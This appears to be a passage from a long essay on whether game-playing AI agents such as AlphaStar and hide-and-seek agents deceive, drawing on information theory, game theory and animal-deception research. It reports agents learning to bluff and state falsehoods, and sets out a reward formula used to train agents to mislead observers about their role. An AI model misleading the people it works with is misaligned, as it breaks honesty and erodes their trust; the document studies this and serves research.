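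The other candidate for what counts as a belief is a disposition to act. If a defender sends its army north whenever an attack there is more likely than not, then marching north implies that it puts the probability of an attack there above one half. This test doesn't require inspecting the network, and it works for people and animals too. It also credits very simple agents with beliefs. Mitri's robots had no memory, but they turned toward blue light, so by this test they believed something about where the food was.

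A network might hold a good estimate of where the attack will come that never influences its moves, or it might defend the north because that base has more workers, not because it expects an attack there. The best evidence of an induced false belief would therefore be that, after the feint, the estimate in memory shifts toward the wrong site and the army goes there because of that estimate.

### Measuring how far a signal misleads

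The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure in 2010 that doesn't depend on the receiver having a mind. He wanted a theory that would cover signals between bacteria, so he described only how a signal changes probabilities. Artiga and Paternotte, in *Deception: a functional account* (2017), give his formula as

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q|m) / P(q) ),

where m is the signal, q is a possible state of the world, P(q) is the probability of that state before the signal, and P(q|m) is its probability afterward. The answer comes out in bits. A signal that doubles the probability of a state carries +1 bit about it, one that halves the probability carries −1, and one that changes nothing carries 0.

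Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. These conditions are equivalent when there are only two possible states, but with three or more, the second can count an informative signal as misinformation. Fallis and Lewis show this with a shell game in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from one third to one half. One of those cups is empty, so by Skyrms's test, finding the third cup empty misinformed you, even though you plainly learned something. The same applies to a defender whose scout correctly rules out one of three bases.

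Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads when it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. They measure accuracy with scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts. The Brier rule, for example, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth, counting the actual state as 1 and the others as 0, so that a lower score is better. If the ball is under the first cup, the score before you look is

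(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.67,

and afterward it is (1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0² = 0.5. You are closer to the truth, so nothing misled you.

Other scoring rules exist, and Fallis and Lewis don't choose between them. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the actual state, so it gives the same results as Skyrms's formula applied to that state. All the rules agree when there are two possibilities. With more than two, a signal may lower the probability of the truth while also ruling out a falsehood, and it can be debatable whether the receiver is better or worse off overall.

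It also matters whose probabilities go into the formula. An analyst could calculate P(q|m) by counting how often an attack followed a given display across thousands of replays. Or P(q|m) could be the opponent's own estimate, read from its network or inferred from its play. The two are equal if the opponent has learned the frequencies correctly. Otherwise, only its own estimate can show whether it was fooled.

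### One feint and many feints

Suppose an attack is equally likely in the north and in the south. Before it comes, the defender sees a force at one of the two sites, and with probability f that is the wrong site. If f is 0.2 and the defender knows this, it assigns a probability of 0.8 that the attack will come at the site where it saw the force.

If the display is honest, the probability of the true site has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, which is log₂(0.8/0.5) = +0.68 bits. If it is a feint, the probability of the true site has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, which is −1.32 bits. The average over many attacks is

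0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ +0.28 bits.

So a feint does about twice as much damage as an honest display does good, but the defender is still better off watching the displays than ignoring them. The same is true under the Brier rule, where lower is better: the defender averages 0.32, compared with 0.5 for one who sees nothing. Watching never hurts, on average, a defender who knows the true rate, because the average gain in bits is the mutual information, which is never negative.

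If the attacker feints half of the time, a force in the north is equally likely to mean an attack in the north or in the south. The defender's estimate therefore stays at 0.5 whatever it sees, as it would if fog covered both sites. The attacker is still moving decoys, but against this defender they only conceal. If the attacker feints more than half of the time, the defender can treat a force at one site as evidence of an attack at the other, and at f = 0.8 it again gains 0.28 bits of information from the display.

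The result changes if the defender has the wrong rate in mind. Say it expects feints 20% of the time and the attacker now feints 60% of the time. The average is

0.4 × 0.68 − 0.6 × 1.32 ≈ −0.52 bits,

and this defender would be better off with its eyes shut. The average turns negative once the true rate passes about 34%.

| Feint rate the defender expects | True feint rate | Bits from an honest display | Bits from a feint | Average |
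|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | +0.68 | −1.32 | +0.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | +0.68 | −1.32 | −0.52 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.32 | +0.26 | +0.03 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.32 | +0.26 | −0.20 |

Skyrms's definition of deception and the one in Park's survey of AI deception both use the word "systematic", and the example shows that it can mean two things. It can mean that the deception is a regular habit, as when an attacker feints on every fifth attack and the well-informed defender assigns 80% probability to the wrong site each time. It can also mean that the deception leaves the defender worse informed over many games, which happens only if the defender's expectations are mistaken or out of date.

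### Feints that the opponent expects

Game theorists mostly study equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) shows that players can still be deceived at equilibrium. Sobel counts a message or action as deceptive when it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. By that standard, deception is typical in zero-sum games (where one side's gain is the other's loss) in which an informed player acts partly at random and the other player sees the action. The engineer João Hespanha likewise writes that equilibrium policies can "exhibit deception and counter-deception".

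Sobel's baseline is less useful for distinguishing hiding from misleading. An attacker that hides its real army when it could have shown it leaves the defender further from the truth than necessary, and Sobel's informal definition, read literally, counts this as deception. The measure in bits compares the defender's belief with its own starting belief, so merely hiding an army scores zero.

Fallis and Lewis describe a case of deception at equilibrium in an imaginary species. Some females live on land, some are amphibious, and some live only in water. The first two types do best by mating on the beach. A male gets 10 points if he takes a land female to dry land or an amphibious one to the water, 0 if he mixes them up, and 8 if he takes either to the beach. Females of these two types signal their own type 7/9 of the time and the other type 2/9 of the time. A male who receives the "land" signal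 can expect only 7.8 points from dry land, so he chooses the beach. When an amphibious female sends that signal, the probability he assigns to her being amphibious drops from 1/3 to 2/9, and Fallis and Lewis argue that she has deceived him.

But they also describe another equilibrium, in which both types send the same vague signal, in effect "land or amphibious". The male again goes to the beach, and every player gets the same payoff as before. So the females do no better by sending false signals than by leaving him uninformed.

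The closest model to a StarCraft feint is in *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006). Its best-known historical example is the Allied deception before the 1944 Normandy landings, which used inflatable tanks, fake radio traffic and an army that didn't exist to suggest an invasion at Calais. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings.

In the model, an attacker divides its force between two sites, one of which matters more. The defender gets an imperfect signal of which site has the larger force, then divides its own troops. If the signal is noisy, the attacker makes a small feint every time and sends most of its force to the real target. If the signal is reliable, a small feint is useless because the defender can see that it's small. Always making a large feint fails too, because the defender would do the opposite of what the signal suggests. So the attacker sometimes sends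 everything to the real target, and sometimes uses more than half its force as the feint and attacks with the rest.

A defender that cares only about its average result learns nothing from the signal. Hendricks and McAfee show that when signals are reliable, the attacker feints just often enough to leave this defender with the same beliefs after the signal as before it. If the signal always reveals the larger force, the attacker feints half of the time, as in the second row of the table. A more cautious defender, which dislikes leaving either site undefended, does learn something from the signal on average.

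In the extreme case where the defender learns nothing from the signal, it still sends three quarters of its troops to the site the signal points to. Any other division would suit the defender equally well, but only this one keeps the attacker from preferring to feint always or never. The troops therefore follow the feint although the defender's beliefs haven't changed. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its troop movements would wrongly conclude that the feint had persuaded it. This is a serious problem for treating belief as a disposition to act, and it means that a replay of defenders rushing to the wrong base isn't enough to prove that they had a false belief.

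Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, reaches a similar result for decoys, which can at most make scouting worthless against an opponent who understands the game. Each player prepares one of two actions and receives a scouting report on the other's preparations. A player can also send a decoy report, which replaces the real one with some probability. If decoys always get through, a player's best policy is to make half of them false. If they often fail, more of them have to be false to offset the real reports. For example, if real reports are right 75% of the time and half of the decoys get through, Kuhle's formula makes 75% of decoys false, and the reports the opponent receives are then right exactly half of the time.

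### Opponents with the wrong expectations

Kuhle points out that an opponent who doesn't know about decoys is worse off. In the same example, the other player could make every decoy false. Only 37.5% of the reports would then be right, so an opponent who trusted them would do worse than by tossing a coin.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and take advantage of them. They hold that nobody can deceive a player who perfectly understands the opponent's strategy. Their criterion is whether the player reasoned incorrectly, while Sobel's is how far the resulting belief is from the truth. For example, a defender who knows the feint rate and assigns 80% probability to the wrong site has a belief far from the truth. But the defender reached that belief by correct reasoning, so Ettinger and Jehiel would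 find no error to exploit.

The victims in their theory aren't fools either. They know how others behave on average over a group of situations, but they treat every situation in the group alike. One of their examples is the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose 30% of people are honest and always look others in the eye, while the other 70% are manipulative and do so only when they have something to gain, which is in one encounter out of five. Somebody who knows only these averages will give a person who looks her in the eye a probability of

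0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.68

of being honest. But in the encounters where there is something to gain, everybody makes eye contact, so it is no evidence of anything. The right figure is still 0.3.

A neural network could easily make this kind of mistake, since it can't learn a separate response for every StarCraft position and has to treat many of them alike. For example, a small force outside a base might usually mean a real attack, but usually be a feint when the attacker has built transports. A defender whose network ignores the transports may have the overall rate of feints right and still fall for the feint whenever the attacker has transports. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) lists explaining where such groupings come from as a next step for the theory. In a trained agent they come from training, which should break up groupings that repeatedly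 cause losses, provided that the agent meets the feint often enough.

A player who can be deceived can also make others vulnerable to deception. Hendricks and McAfee note that fully rational players who are pure rivals communicate nothing when sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs. But they also report a 2003 result by Vincent Crawford, who added some players of limited rationality to a game of this type and found that a fully rational sender could then sometimes fool even a fully rational receiver.

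### Does self-play produce well-informed opponents?

Self-play tends to make an opponent harder to deceive. Whenever a feint wins a game, the defender loses, and training makes the agent slightly less likely to fall for such a feint again. An agent that plays only its current self also faces feints exactly as often as it makes them. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Ettinger and Jehiel recall, a rational player can guarantee itself a certain minimum result whatever the other side does. If training reached equilibrium, no trick could push the opponent's result below that minimum.

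Training may not settle on fixed strategies. Suppose that attackers who feint 20% of the time discover that feinting more often works better, and increase to 60%. Defenders who still expect 20% are now worse off for watching the displays, at −0.52 bits. Once the defenders adapt, the displays are almost uninformative, at +0.03 bits. The benefit of frequent feints no longer outweighs their drawbacks, so the attackers return to 20%. The defenders still expect frequent feints, so honest displays now mislead them, and watching gives them an average of −0.20 bits. Strategies can cycle like this for a long time, as in rock-paper-scissors, and after each change one side is briefly wrong about the other.

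Fallis and Lewis give a similar example involving fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. When the mimicry began, the flash made a male far too confident that he had found a mate. At equilibrium, the flash raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that it no longer misleads him, though they admit that it still seems deceptive. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offers a different account of what signals mean, on which the mimicry does mislead him. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the flash stops being deceptive once males have "priced in" the predators. The first conclusion seems right about the male's accuracy, since he isn't overestimating his chances of finding a mate. But he still gets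 eaten because he doesn't know which kind of female is flashing at him.

Opponents can also take a long time to adapt. OpenAI's seekers needed 75 million games to learn to counter forts. They lagged in skill rather than belief, but the delay shows how slowly one side may respond to the other. DeepMind's league also kept frozen opponents, which don't learn and so keep falling for the same feint. This could keep rewarding a trick that no longer fools current opponents. The effect was probably small in the games that favored difficult opponents, because the rule for choosing them gave very little weight to an opponent that the agent nearly always beat.

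The gap in expectations is biggest between the agents and people. An agent learns from its own copies how often to expect a feint or bluff, while people learn this from other people. DeepNash's human opponent, who mistook a chasing Scout for a 10, had presumably seen few players chase an 8 with such a weak piece. The language models that played Solly assumed that almost nobody bluffs, which is even further from the true rate than the 20% the defender expects.

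The agent can be misled in the same way. If it has learned that a visible force is followed by an attack 80% of the time, a person who feints 60% of the time will mislead it on average. If the agent's network no longer changes, the person can keep doing this in every game, whereas a human opponent would eventually catch on. MaNa's raids were a doubtful case of deception, but they worked repeatedly against AlphaStar's prototype, and a feint that exploited a wrong expectation could work repeatedly too.

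### When both sides run the same policy

Two copies of one policy, like the hiders and seekers in OpenAI's main experiments, have the same habits, so neither can have a secret tendency to feint. Either can still have a secret plan for a particular game, because each has its own observations and memory.

Even the shared habits may be less transparent than this suggests, because making a feint and recognizing one are different skills. Kuhle opens his paper with the tennis player Boris Becker, who used to stick out his tongue in the direction of his serve. Andre Agassi noticed and kept breaking his serve, while Becker, unaware of the habit, told his wife that it was as if Agassi could read his mind. A network could likewise feint in a recognizable style when it attacks and fail to recognize that style when it defends.

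Sharing parameters between players makes an opponent harder to fool. When one copy fools another, training updates the network they share to make the feint more likely and falling for it less likely. The network might also reuse what it learned as an attacker when it defends. Such reuse could be one reason the hide-and-seek agents needed more games when each had its own network, although Baker and colleagues didn't test this.

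By one definition, an agent can't deceive its own copy. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (McWhirter, 2016) defines deception, roughly, as benefiting from using a signal differently from the way the whole population of senders uses it. Artiga and Paternotte report McWhirter's conclusion that no behavior can be deceptive in a uniform population. An agent and its current copy are about as uniform as a population can be. In AlphaStar's league, by contrast, an exploiter that feinted far more often than the other agents could have deceived them.

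Fallis and Lewis reject McWhirter's definition. In their imaginary species, an amphibious female who sends the "land" signal leaves the male further from the truth, even if every female follows the same rule. They are right that a signal can mislead on a single occasion in this way. But McWhirter's definition fits misleading on average fairly well, because an opponent that has learned the population's average habits is most likely to be misled by a player who departs from them.

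An agent that fools its own copy does not deceive itself in the ordinary sense, in which one person both has the truth and keeps it from herself. The attacker's memory holds the real plan and the defender's holds the false estimate, but neither holds both. A somewhat closer case arises during training. Like AlphaStar, the hide-and-seek agents were trained with the help of a second network that received more information than they did, in this case the full state of the game, so one part of the training system had information that another part lacked when it acted. But the second network only helped to grade the agents' actions. It did not give them false evidence or help choose their moves.

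Something more like self-deception would have to happen inside a single agent. For example, a probe could find a good estimate in the agent's memory that the attack is coming from the south, while its moves showed that it was acting on a different estimate that pointed north. But this mismatch might only mean that the network never learned to use what it had stored.

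## Can behaviour that nobody designed count as deception?

A feint by a trained agent may give its opponent a false belief and still not be deception, because Carson's and Mahon's definitions require the deceiver to intend that belief. The programmers didn't intend it, since they never thought of the feint, and on many views a neural network can't intend anything. One could accept this and say that such agents mislead without deceiving, or define intention so that a network can have it. Biologists, who face the same difficulty with insects, leave intention out and ask what function the behaviour serves.

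### Misleading without deceiving

Steffi misled Paul about the Lewis talk without meaning to, and most people would hesitate to call that deception. The philosopher Alfred Mele accepts that a person can deceive someone unintentionally, but Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, replies that misleading someone by accident or by mistake isn't deceiving them.

If deception always requires an intention, and networks have none, then neither a fort nor a feint is deception. The fort would not count anyway, since the seekers seem to have had the right idea about where the hiders were. The feint would still be misleading, but only in the way that lost soldiers wandering up the north road could mislead an enemy.

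But lost soldiers fool a defender once, by luck. If training has strengthened a diversion over thousands of games because defenders fell for it, the agent will repeat the diversion, probably when it would do the most damage. The strict view leaves us without a word for this difference. We would have to invent one, and people would then use it to ask all the questions they now ask about AI deception.

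### Intention as what a behavior depends on

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep the intention but define it by behavior alone. A structural causal game is a diagram in which arrows show how chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs affect one another. A researcher can change one part of it and work out what the players would have done instead. The definitions rely on such changes:

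- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false.
- An agent intends an effect if that effect was its reason for acting. Had the effect already been certain, it would have done something else.
- One agent deceives another about a claim if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other believes the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

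The main example is a small war game. A commander is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the commander knows which. The enemy sees the commander defend or retreat, then decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the enemy only if the commander is weak. The commander earns 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, the commander always defends and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat.

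A weak commander who defends meets every condition for deception. Defending earns it 2 points, compared with 1 for retreating and being attacked. The enemy "believes" that the commander is strong, because it holds off as if it knew so and would have attacked had it known the truth. The commander intends the enemy to hold off, since it would retreat and earn 3 if the enemy were going to hold off anyway. The commander defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behavior doesn't depend on being strong, and by this definition it doesn't believe that it is.

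In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) had a program learn the commander's part by trial and error. Without safeguards, it learned to bluff, although it was rewarded only for points. They could also check the definition of deception automatically by going through every possible starting situation, which is practical only because the game is tiny.

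The bluff is an odd model of deception, though. The enemy gave the commander a 90% chance of being strong before the game, and it still does after seeing the commander defend, because strong and weak commanders both defend. By Skyrms's measure, the bluff carries zero bits of information. In the terms used so far, this is concealment, because the commander has withheld the evidence that a retreat would have given, much like the seller who burned the surveyor's letter.

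In Sahbane and colleagues' other game, the program states a falsehood. It sees a number from 0 to 2 and announces one, and a listener bets on which number it saw. In 10% of games the program earns more if the listener bets on the wrong number, and it learned to make a false announcement in those games. The listener still does best by betting on the announced number. For a listener who knows these rates, a false announcement lowers the probability of the true number from 1/3 to 0.1, a change of −1.74 bits. Both games get the same result under Ward's definition, so it can't be used to separate concealing from misleading.

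The definition also counts guesses as beliefs. Suppose a seeker may open only one of four rooms. It acts as it would if it knew the hider was in the room it picks, and it would pick a different room if it knew the hider was elsewhere. Under the definition, it therefore believes the hider is in the room it picks, even if it gives that room a probability of one quarter. Ward and his co-authors acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief may be more precise than a yes-or-no one.

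By this definition, the fort still isn't deception, because seekers who drag a ramp over to it are acting on a true belief. A hider behind a box probably isn't deceiving anyone either. It loses points as soon as it is seen, so it would get behind the box even if the seeker were going to leave the room anyway.

One way to apply the definition to the feint is to ask whether AlphaStar would still have sent the eight soldiers north if the defenders had been going there anyway. It would still have had a reason to if the soldiers were meant to kill workers, but not if they were only a decoy.

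The question is ambiguous for a trained network, however. A finished network that can't see the defenders' plans will send the soldiers just as before, so the question must be about what the agent would have learned if defenders had always gone north regardless. Sahbane and colleagues describe agents this way, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Intention then depends partly on training, and the network doesn't need to contain anything like a plan to fool someone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) reports that a definition of intention can be used to infer reinforcement learning agents' intentions from their behaviour. But the 2023 paper warns that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

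### What fireflies have instead

A *Photuris* firefly surely has no intentions about what the males it lures believe. The fork-tailed drongo, a bird, gives false alarm calls that scare meerkats away from their prey, then takes the food. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, calls this deception in the biological sense, whether or not the drongo intends to mislead.

Biologists can't just drop the requirement of intent, because then every mistaken signal would count as deception. A capuchin monkey that gives the alarm because it wrongly thinks a predator is near also misinforms its group. Biologists usually solve this by looking at who gains and who loses. In Skyrms's version, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Mistaken alarms don't systematically benefit the caller, so they aren't deceptive.

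In a zero-sum game, these payoff conditions barely help to identify deception, because every tactic that works, including locking the ramps, benefits one side at the other's expense. Only the misinformation condition could distinguish a feint from a locked ramp.

Artiga and Paternotte think the payoff conditions are wrong even for animals. A bird that mistakes a stick insect for a twig may lose nothing if there is plenty of other prey. People tell white lies that help the person who believes them, sometimes to the liar's slight disadvantage. Artiga and Paternotte had only imaginary examples of animals doing this, but Birch gives a real one in which the deceived animal at least benefits. Adult pied babblers make a purring call when they bring food, and their young learn to come begging when they hear it. After an alarm, adults make the same call without food, and the fledglings move toward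 them and away from the predator.

Artiga and Paternotte also object that definitions like Skyrms's cover only signals. A stick insect isn't signalling, and soldiers on a road may not be either.

### Deception as a function

Their alternative is based on function, meaning the effect that explains why something exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection kept them. Intentions can also give things functions. A screwdriver is for driving screws, even if nobody ever uses it, because somebody made it for that.

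Artiga and Paternotte define a state as deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to prevent some piece of information from being acquired, and it succeeds. Under this definition, a capuchin that gives a mistaken alarm call is not a deceiver, because alarm calls exist thanks to the many times they were accurate.

The definition's clause about failing to acquire information is meant to cover animals that withhold it, such as one that finds food and stays silent. It also makes hiding count as deception whenever its function is to keep others ignorant. Mitri's robots, which evolved to turn off their lights near food, would be deceiving under this clause but only concealing without it. Much of the disagreement over whether game-playing agents "deceive" is about whether to accept the clause.

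Krstić extends the functional view to people. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils. On Krstić's account, wide pupils are attractive because they suggest sexual arousal, but the women had no way of knowing that and only wanted to look beautiful. They misled people without intending to, but not by accident, because the treatment worked by creating a false impression of arousal.

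A trained network could likewise use a feint that wins games by misleading opponents, even though nothing in the network represents that the feint works this way. But the argument depends on why the tactic works. The women would not have deceived anyone if wide pupils were attractive in themselves, as blue eyes may be.

### Does training give a tactic a function?

Mitri's robots were selected in a fairly literal sense, since each generation descended from the best robots of the previous one. Reinforcement learning has no parents or offspring, but a behavior still persists because of its effects, which seems to be enough for the theory to apply. Birch explicitly allows learning to take the place of natural selection, and Krstić's account requires only natural selection "or some comparable selection process".

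A tactic has no function the first time it appears. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes some animals misuse a signal. They regard this as closer to a collective error than to deception, because the misuse didn't spread through its effect on receivers. Likewise, if an untrained agent happens to send a few soldiers north and the defenders fall for it, that is luck. A million games later, the same move may be deception, if training reinforced it because it fooled defenders. The traditional definition also distinguishes between identical acts with identical results, since the same sentence can be a lie from one person and an honest mistake from another.

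Whether behaviour that nobody designed counts as deception depends on its recent history. Artiga and Paternotte adopt the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why it has lasted recently. This matters for AlphaStar because its training penalised it for drifting away from the human play it had copied. If a feint survived the league because defenders kept falling for it, then misleading them is its function. If only the penalty preserved it, the agent feints because people do, and misleading defenders is not the feint's function.

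Some habits may have no function. A win tends to strengthen whatever the agent did beforehand, including actions that made no difference, so a pointless habit can persist for a while alongside useful ones.

### False belief, ignorance or lost time?

Even a tactic that training kept because it helped the agent has several effects, and only some of them involve what the opponent believes. One way to find the effect that matters is to ask whether training would have kept the tactic without that effect. The answers in this table are judgments based on the evidence described so far, since nobody has rerun the training to check.

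| Tactic | Effect that probably explains why it was kept | Deceptive if causing ignorance is enough? | Deceptive only if it causes a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the ramps | The seekers lose a tool | No | No |
| Building a fort | The boxes block the seekers' view and their way in | Doubtful | No |
| Turning off the light near food | Other robots don't learn where the food is | Yes | No |
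| Chasing an 8 with a Scout | The opponent takes the Scout for a stronger piece | Yes | Yes |
| Sending a few soldiers north | The defenders leave the south | Depends on why they leave | Depends on why they leave |

The fort is a doubtful case of deception because two of its effects always occurred together. Whenever the boxes blocked the seekers' view, the hiders scored and the seekers lacked information about exactly where the hiders were. The predictable forts around the food suggest that the seekers' ignorance added little, although someone who accepts the clause about ignorance could say that not seeing the hiders is itself a failure to acquire information.

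A feint has a longer chain of effects. The soldiers appear on the road, the defender's estimate shifts, its army leaves, the southern base falls, and the agent wins. Krstić holds that a thing's function is the nearest effect for which selection kept it, and calls every later effect a "result". The heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of blood is a result. Applied literally, this rule might make the feint's function just to put soldiers on the road, which by itself misleads nobody. Krstić presumably needs the function to be the next effect, the shift in the defender's estimate.

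The shift in the defenders' estimate may not explain why the feint survived. AlphaStar's second network, which judged positions during training, received the opponent's observations but not its beliefs. It could respond when the enemy army moved, whatever the reason. MaNa's raids pulled an army home without any false belief, and in Hendricks and McAfee's extreme case, defenders follow a feint although it hasn't changed their estimate. Defenders might also know that a force is probably a decoy and still be unable to ignore it, so the agent gains only the time they lose responding to it. If the habit persisted because of cases like these, its function is to draw troops away, and any false belief is a by-product.

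### Agents rewarded for misleading

This uncertainty mostly disappears when the reward itself depends on false beliefs. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built agents with such a reward for a game called *Rescue the General*. In the game's main scenario, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to safety, one red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and a green soldier harvests wood. The blue soldiers can't see who is red, so the red soldier has to avoid giving itself away.

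Their method, Bayesian Belief Manipulation, gives the red player a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where

ρ = P(action | true role) / P(action).

The numerator is the probability that a player with the agent's real role would take the action. The denominator is the average of that probability over all the roles the agent might have, weighted by how likely an observer thinks each role is. Suppose the agent is red and an observer gives that a 25% chance. In this position, red players would shoot toward the general 60% of the time and non-red players 10%. Shooting then has a ρ of about 2.67, so the observer's probability of red rises to 67% and the agent loses 0.98 points. Red players would walk along with the group 10% of the time and non-red players 40%, so walking along has a ρ of about 0.31. It lowers the observer's probability of red to about 8%, and the agent gains 1.18 points.

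An action that is equally likely for every role has a ρ of 1 and gets no bonus, because it leaves the observer as uncertain as before. The bonus is Skyrms's measure for the true role with its sign reversed, so it is positive when an action moves the observer away from the truth. The reward therefore distinguishes concealment from active deception.

Aitchison and colleagues trained one group of agents with a deception bonus for red players and another without it. They kept the bonus to about a quarter of a red player's reward so that winning remained the main goal. Red players trained with the bonus deceived other agents effectively and also got better results. The bonus depends on the agent's own estimate of what others would infer, which may differ from what they actually conclude, so it rewards predicted deception.

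Here the designers intended deception, and training selected actions because they caused it, even though nobody wrote the actions. OpenAI's hiders and AlphaStar had no reward term for deception. Starace and colleagues observe that most of the deception research they evaluated concerns systems designed to deceive, and they treat deception that emerges without design as a qualitatively different problem. On the functional view, the two differ mainly in the evidence. When the reward includes a bonus like this one, we can see from the formula what training selected for, but without one we have to work out which effect of the actions led training to select them.

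### Is ambiguity deceptive too?

Birch objects that the functional definition is too broad, even apart from the clause about ignorance. Suppose monkeys have one alarm call for both leopards and eagles. When a leopard comes, the call makes both a leopard and an eagle more likely from the listener's standpoint, though there is no eagle. By Skyrms's test that is misinformation, and the call's function is to put listeners into this state. A helpful call would then count as deceptive just because the monkeys have too few calls. Fallis and Lewis make a related objection. Requiring a false belief would exclude the alarm call, but it would also rule out deceiving an insect, since insects don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

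Birch's own definition treats deception as a kind of exploitation. The receiver responds to a signal as it does because that response pays off in some other situation, which the signal makes more likely from the receiver's standpoint. The sender's strategy has survived partly because this response benefits the sender. Feints fit this definition well. Defenders march north when they see soldiers there because doing so has stopped real attacks in the north. A fort doesn't fit, because dragging a ramp to it pays off in the situation the seekers are actually in. A feint also doesn't fit if the attacker feints half of the time, because soldiers in the north then no longer make a northern attack more likely.

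In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) accept that their definition needed repair. In the new version, a deceptive trait has the function of partially copying a model so as to cause the same internal representation the model would cause, but with false content. A stick insect, for example, makes a bird represent a twig where there is none. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so their resemblance hides which one a bird is looking at without making the bird represent anything false.

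Artiga and Paternotte have now dropped the clause about ignorance. They write that they included it only because some people might consider ignorance sufficient for deception, and that if hiding the truth were enough, probably all mimicry would be deceptive. Without the clause, camouflage becomes a borderline case, because a moth that matches the bark deceives a bird that already represents the tree as empty, but not one that has no representation of prey at all.

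The new definition works for the game cases. A few soldiers on the road partly copy a real attack, and a Scout chasing an 8 copies the behavior of a 10. A fort copies nothing, although an empty fort built as a decoy would copy an occupied one.

It is hard to say when a network's internal state has false content. On the theories that Artiga and Paternotte mention, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire that function through learning. They admit that this gets complicated when representation and deception evolve together, as they do in self-play. If a fifth of the forces that a defender saw in training were feints, the defender's internal state might mean "an attack is coming here" or "an attack or a feint is coming here". If it means the latter, it is true even during a feint, so the feint does not deceive the defender. Artiga and Paternotte want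 to exclude such either-or meanings but leave the details to other theories. Birch doubts that animal signals have definite false content except in special circumstances, so his definition does not rely on it.

Using probabilities instead doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the question is where the main attack will come, a feint in the north lowers the probability of the true answer. If the possibilities are "nothing is happening", "a real attack in the north" and "a feint in the north", seeing soldiers rules out the first and makes the true one, a feint, more likely, so the defender counts as better informed. Birch objects to Fallis and Lewis's accuracy standard because, for the same reason, it doesn't count the *Photuris* flash as deceptive. The location of the main attack is the more sensible question for a defender that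 has to send its army somewhere, and the feint misleads it about that.

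## What experiment would tell concealment from deception in a trained agent?

Whether a feint is deception depends on which of its effects training rewarded, and watching the agent play can't show which effects those were. People who study animals have had the same problem for decades. They can't ask a chimpanzee what it meant to do, and a chimpanzee that keeps getting food by a trick may understand the trick or may only have learned that it produces food.

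### Chimpanzees that stopped pointing

In a 1979 experiment, Guy Woodruff and David Premack trained four chimpanzees to show people where to find hidden food. They then brought in two new trainers, one who shared any food he found and another who wore a mask and kept it. *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) recounts that only two of the four chimpanzees learned to stop showing the masked trainer the right place, after dozens of trials.

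A chimpanzee that doesn't point gives the trainer no false evidence, so this is concealment at most. The chimpanzee may not even be trying to keep him ignorant. It could have learned a rule like "don't point when you see the mask", because pointing when the mask was there never led to food. The chimpanzees' slow learning fits this explanation.

Hare and his co-authors tried to avoid the problem by testing chimpanzees in situations they hadn't trained for. Eight chimpanzees competed with a person who pulled food out of reach when they came for it. For example, they could approach behind a clear barrier or an opaque one, or towards the person's face or his chest. From the first trials they tended to choose the approach that was harder for him to see, sometimes going a long way round. To check whether they simply liked big barriers, the researchers added a control with two barriers of different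 sizes, both too small to hide behind.

Despite the paper's title, this too is hiding, and hiding may take less understanding of other minds than misleading does. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) reports solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others see and know, but none at that time that they understand false beliefs. An animal with only the first kind of understanding could hide on purpose without being able to plan to mislead others.

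The conditioning objection is true of a game agent, because everything it does comes from reinforcement or imitation. *Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) describes a scale by the psychologist Robert Mitchell that runs from fixed mimicry, through automatic reactions and learned tricks, to planned deception. A dog that limps because limping has gotten it petted is using a learned trick, and needs no idea of what its owner believes. A trained policy probably belongs at the same level. The functional view of deception requires no more than a learned trick, so the experiment only has to find out what the trick achieves and why training kept it.

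### Seventy-five records of primate deception

Whiten and Byrne (1988) sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists for *Tactical deception in primates*. They collected 75 records of apparent deception and sorted the records by what the behavior achieved.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
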